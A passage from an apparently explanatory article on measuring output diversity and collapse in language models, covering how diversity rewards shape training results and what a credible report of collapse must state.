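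The choice of score also affects what a model learns. Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to visit, then drew 100 answers from each. With a reward for quality alone, 97 answers were Tokyo. With an added reward for the average distance between embeddings, 85 were New Orleans or Asheville, because two widely separated groups are enough to produce a large average. Their own method produced eleven cities by rewarding the determinant of the similarity matrix, which approaches zero when replies cluster tightly. The effective numbers of cities under the three rewards work out at 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6.

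Optimising even the better score can lower quality if the reward isn't limited. Chen and colleagues keep the diversity reward within bounds by adding a term to the matrix. When they cut this term to a tenth of its usual size on an instruction-following task, the share of distinct 4-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96. Their three other word-based diversity scores also increased, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Quality therefore needs its own check, even when several diversity measures agree.

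*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds the quality check into training. A response gets credit for diversity only if its quality passes a threshold set for that prompt, and separate penalties discourage superficial ways of raising the score. An evaluator can apply the same idea by computing entropy only over acceptable replies and reporting how many passed. The windows should still contain equal numbers of accepted replies, because small-sample bias alone would make a late window with few accepted replies look less varied. Keeping at least one diversity measure out of training and using it only for evaluation also helps.

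### What a credible report must state

Small decisions about how to count data can change whether a fall in entropy is judged a collapse. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* excluded 12 of 136 GPT-4o conversations because they ended in repeating patterns. That was sensible for a study of grammar, but those 12 would be the main result in a study of collapse. In some charts, Kong and colleagues calculated error bars from 60 ten-round intervals that came from only three sessions. Their statistical tests used a better method, grouping the intervals by session and correcting for the number of comparisons.

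A reader needs the following to judge a claim of collapse:

- the categories, with examples, and how often human labellers agreed with them and with each other
- the window length, the estimator and the threshold, and whether the analyst fixed them before seeing the data
- the number of independent sessions, and how many the analyst excluded and why
- entropy with and without the history, in bits and as an effective number, with the sample size behind each value
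- an interval calculated over sessions, and the date of the change in each session
- the result on a second measure, including a result that disagrees
- quality ratings for early and late replies
- any diversity score that the developers used in training
- short extracts from typical sessions, with the rule for choosing them, and a plain description of what the model repeated
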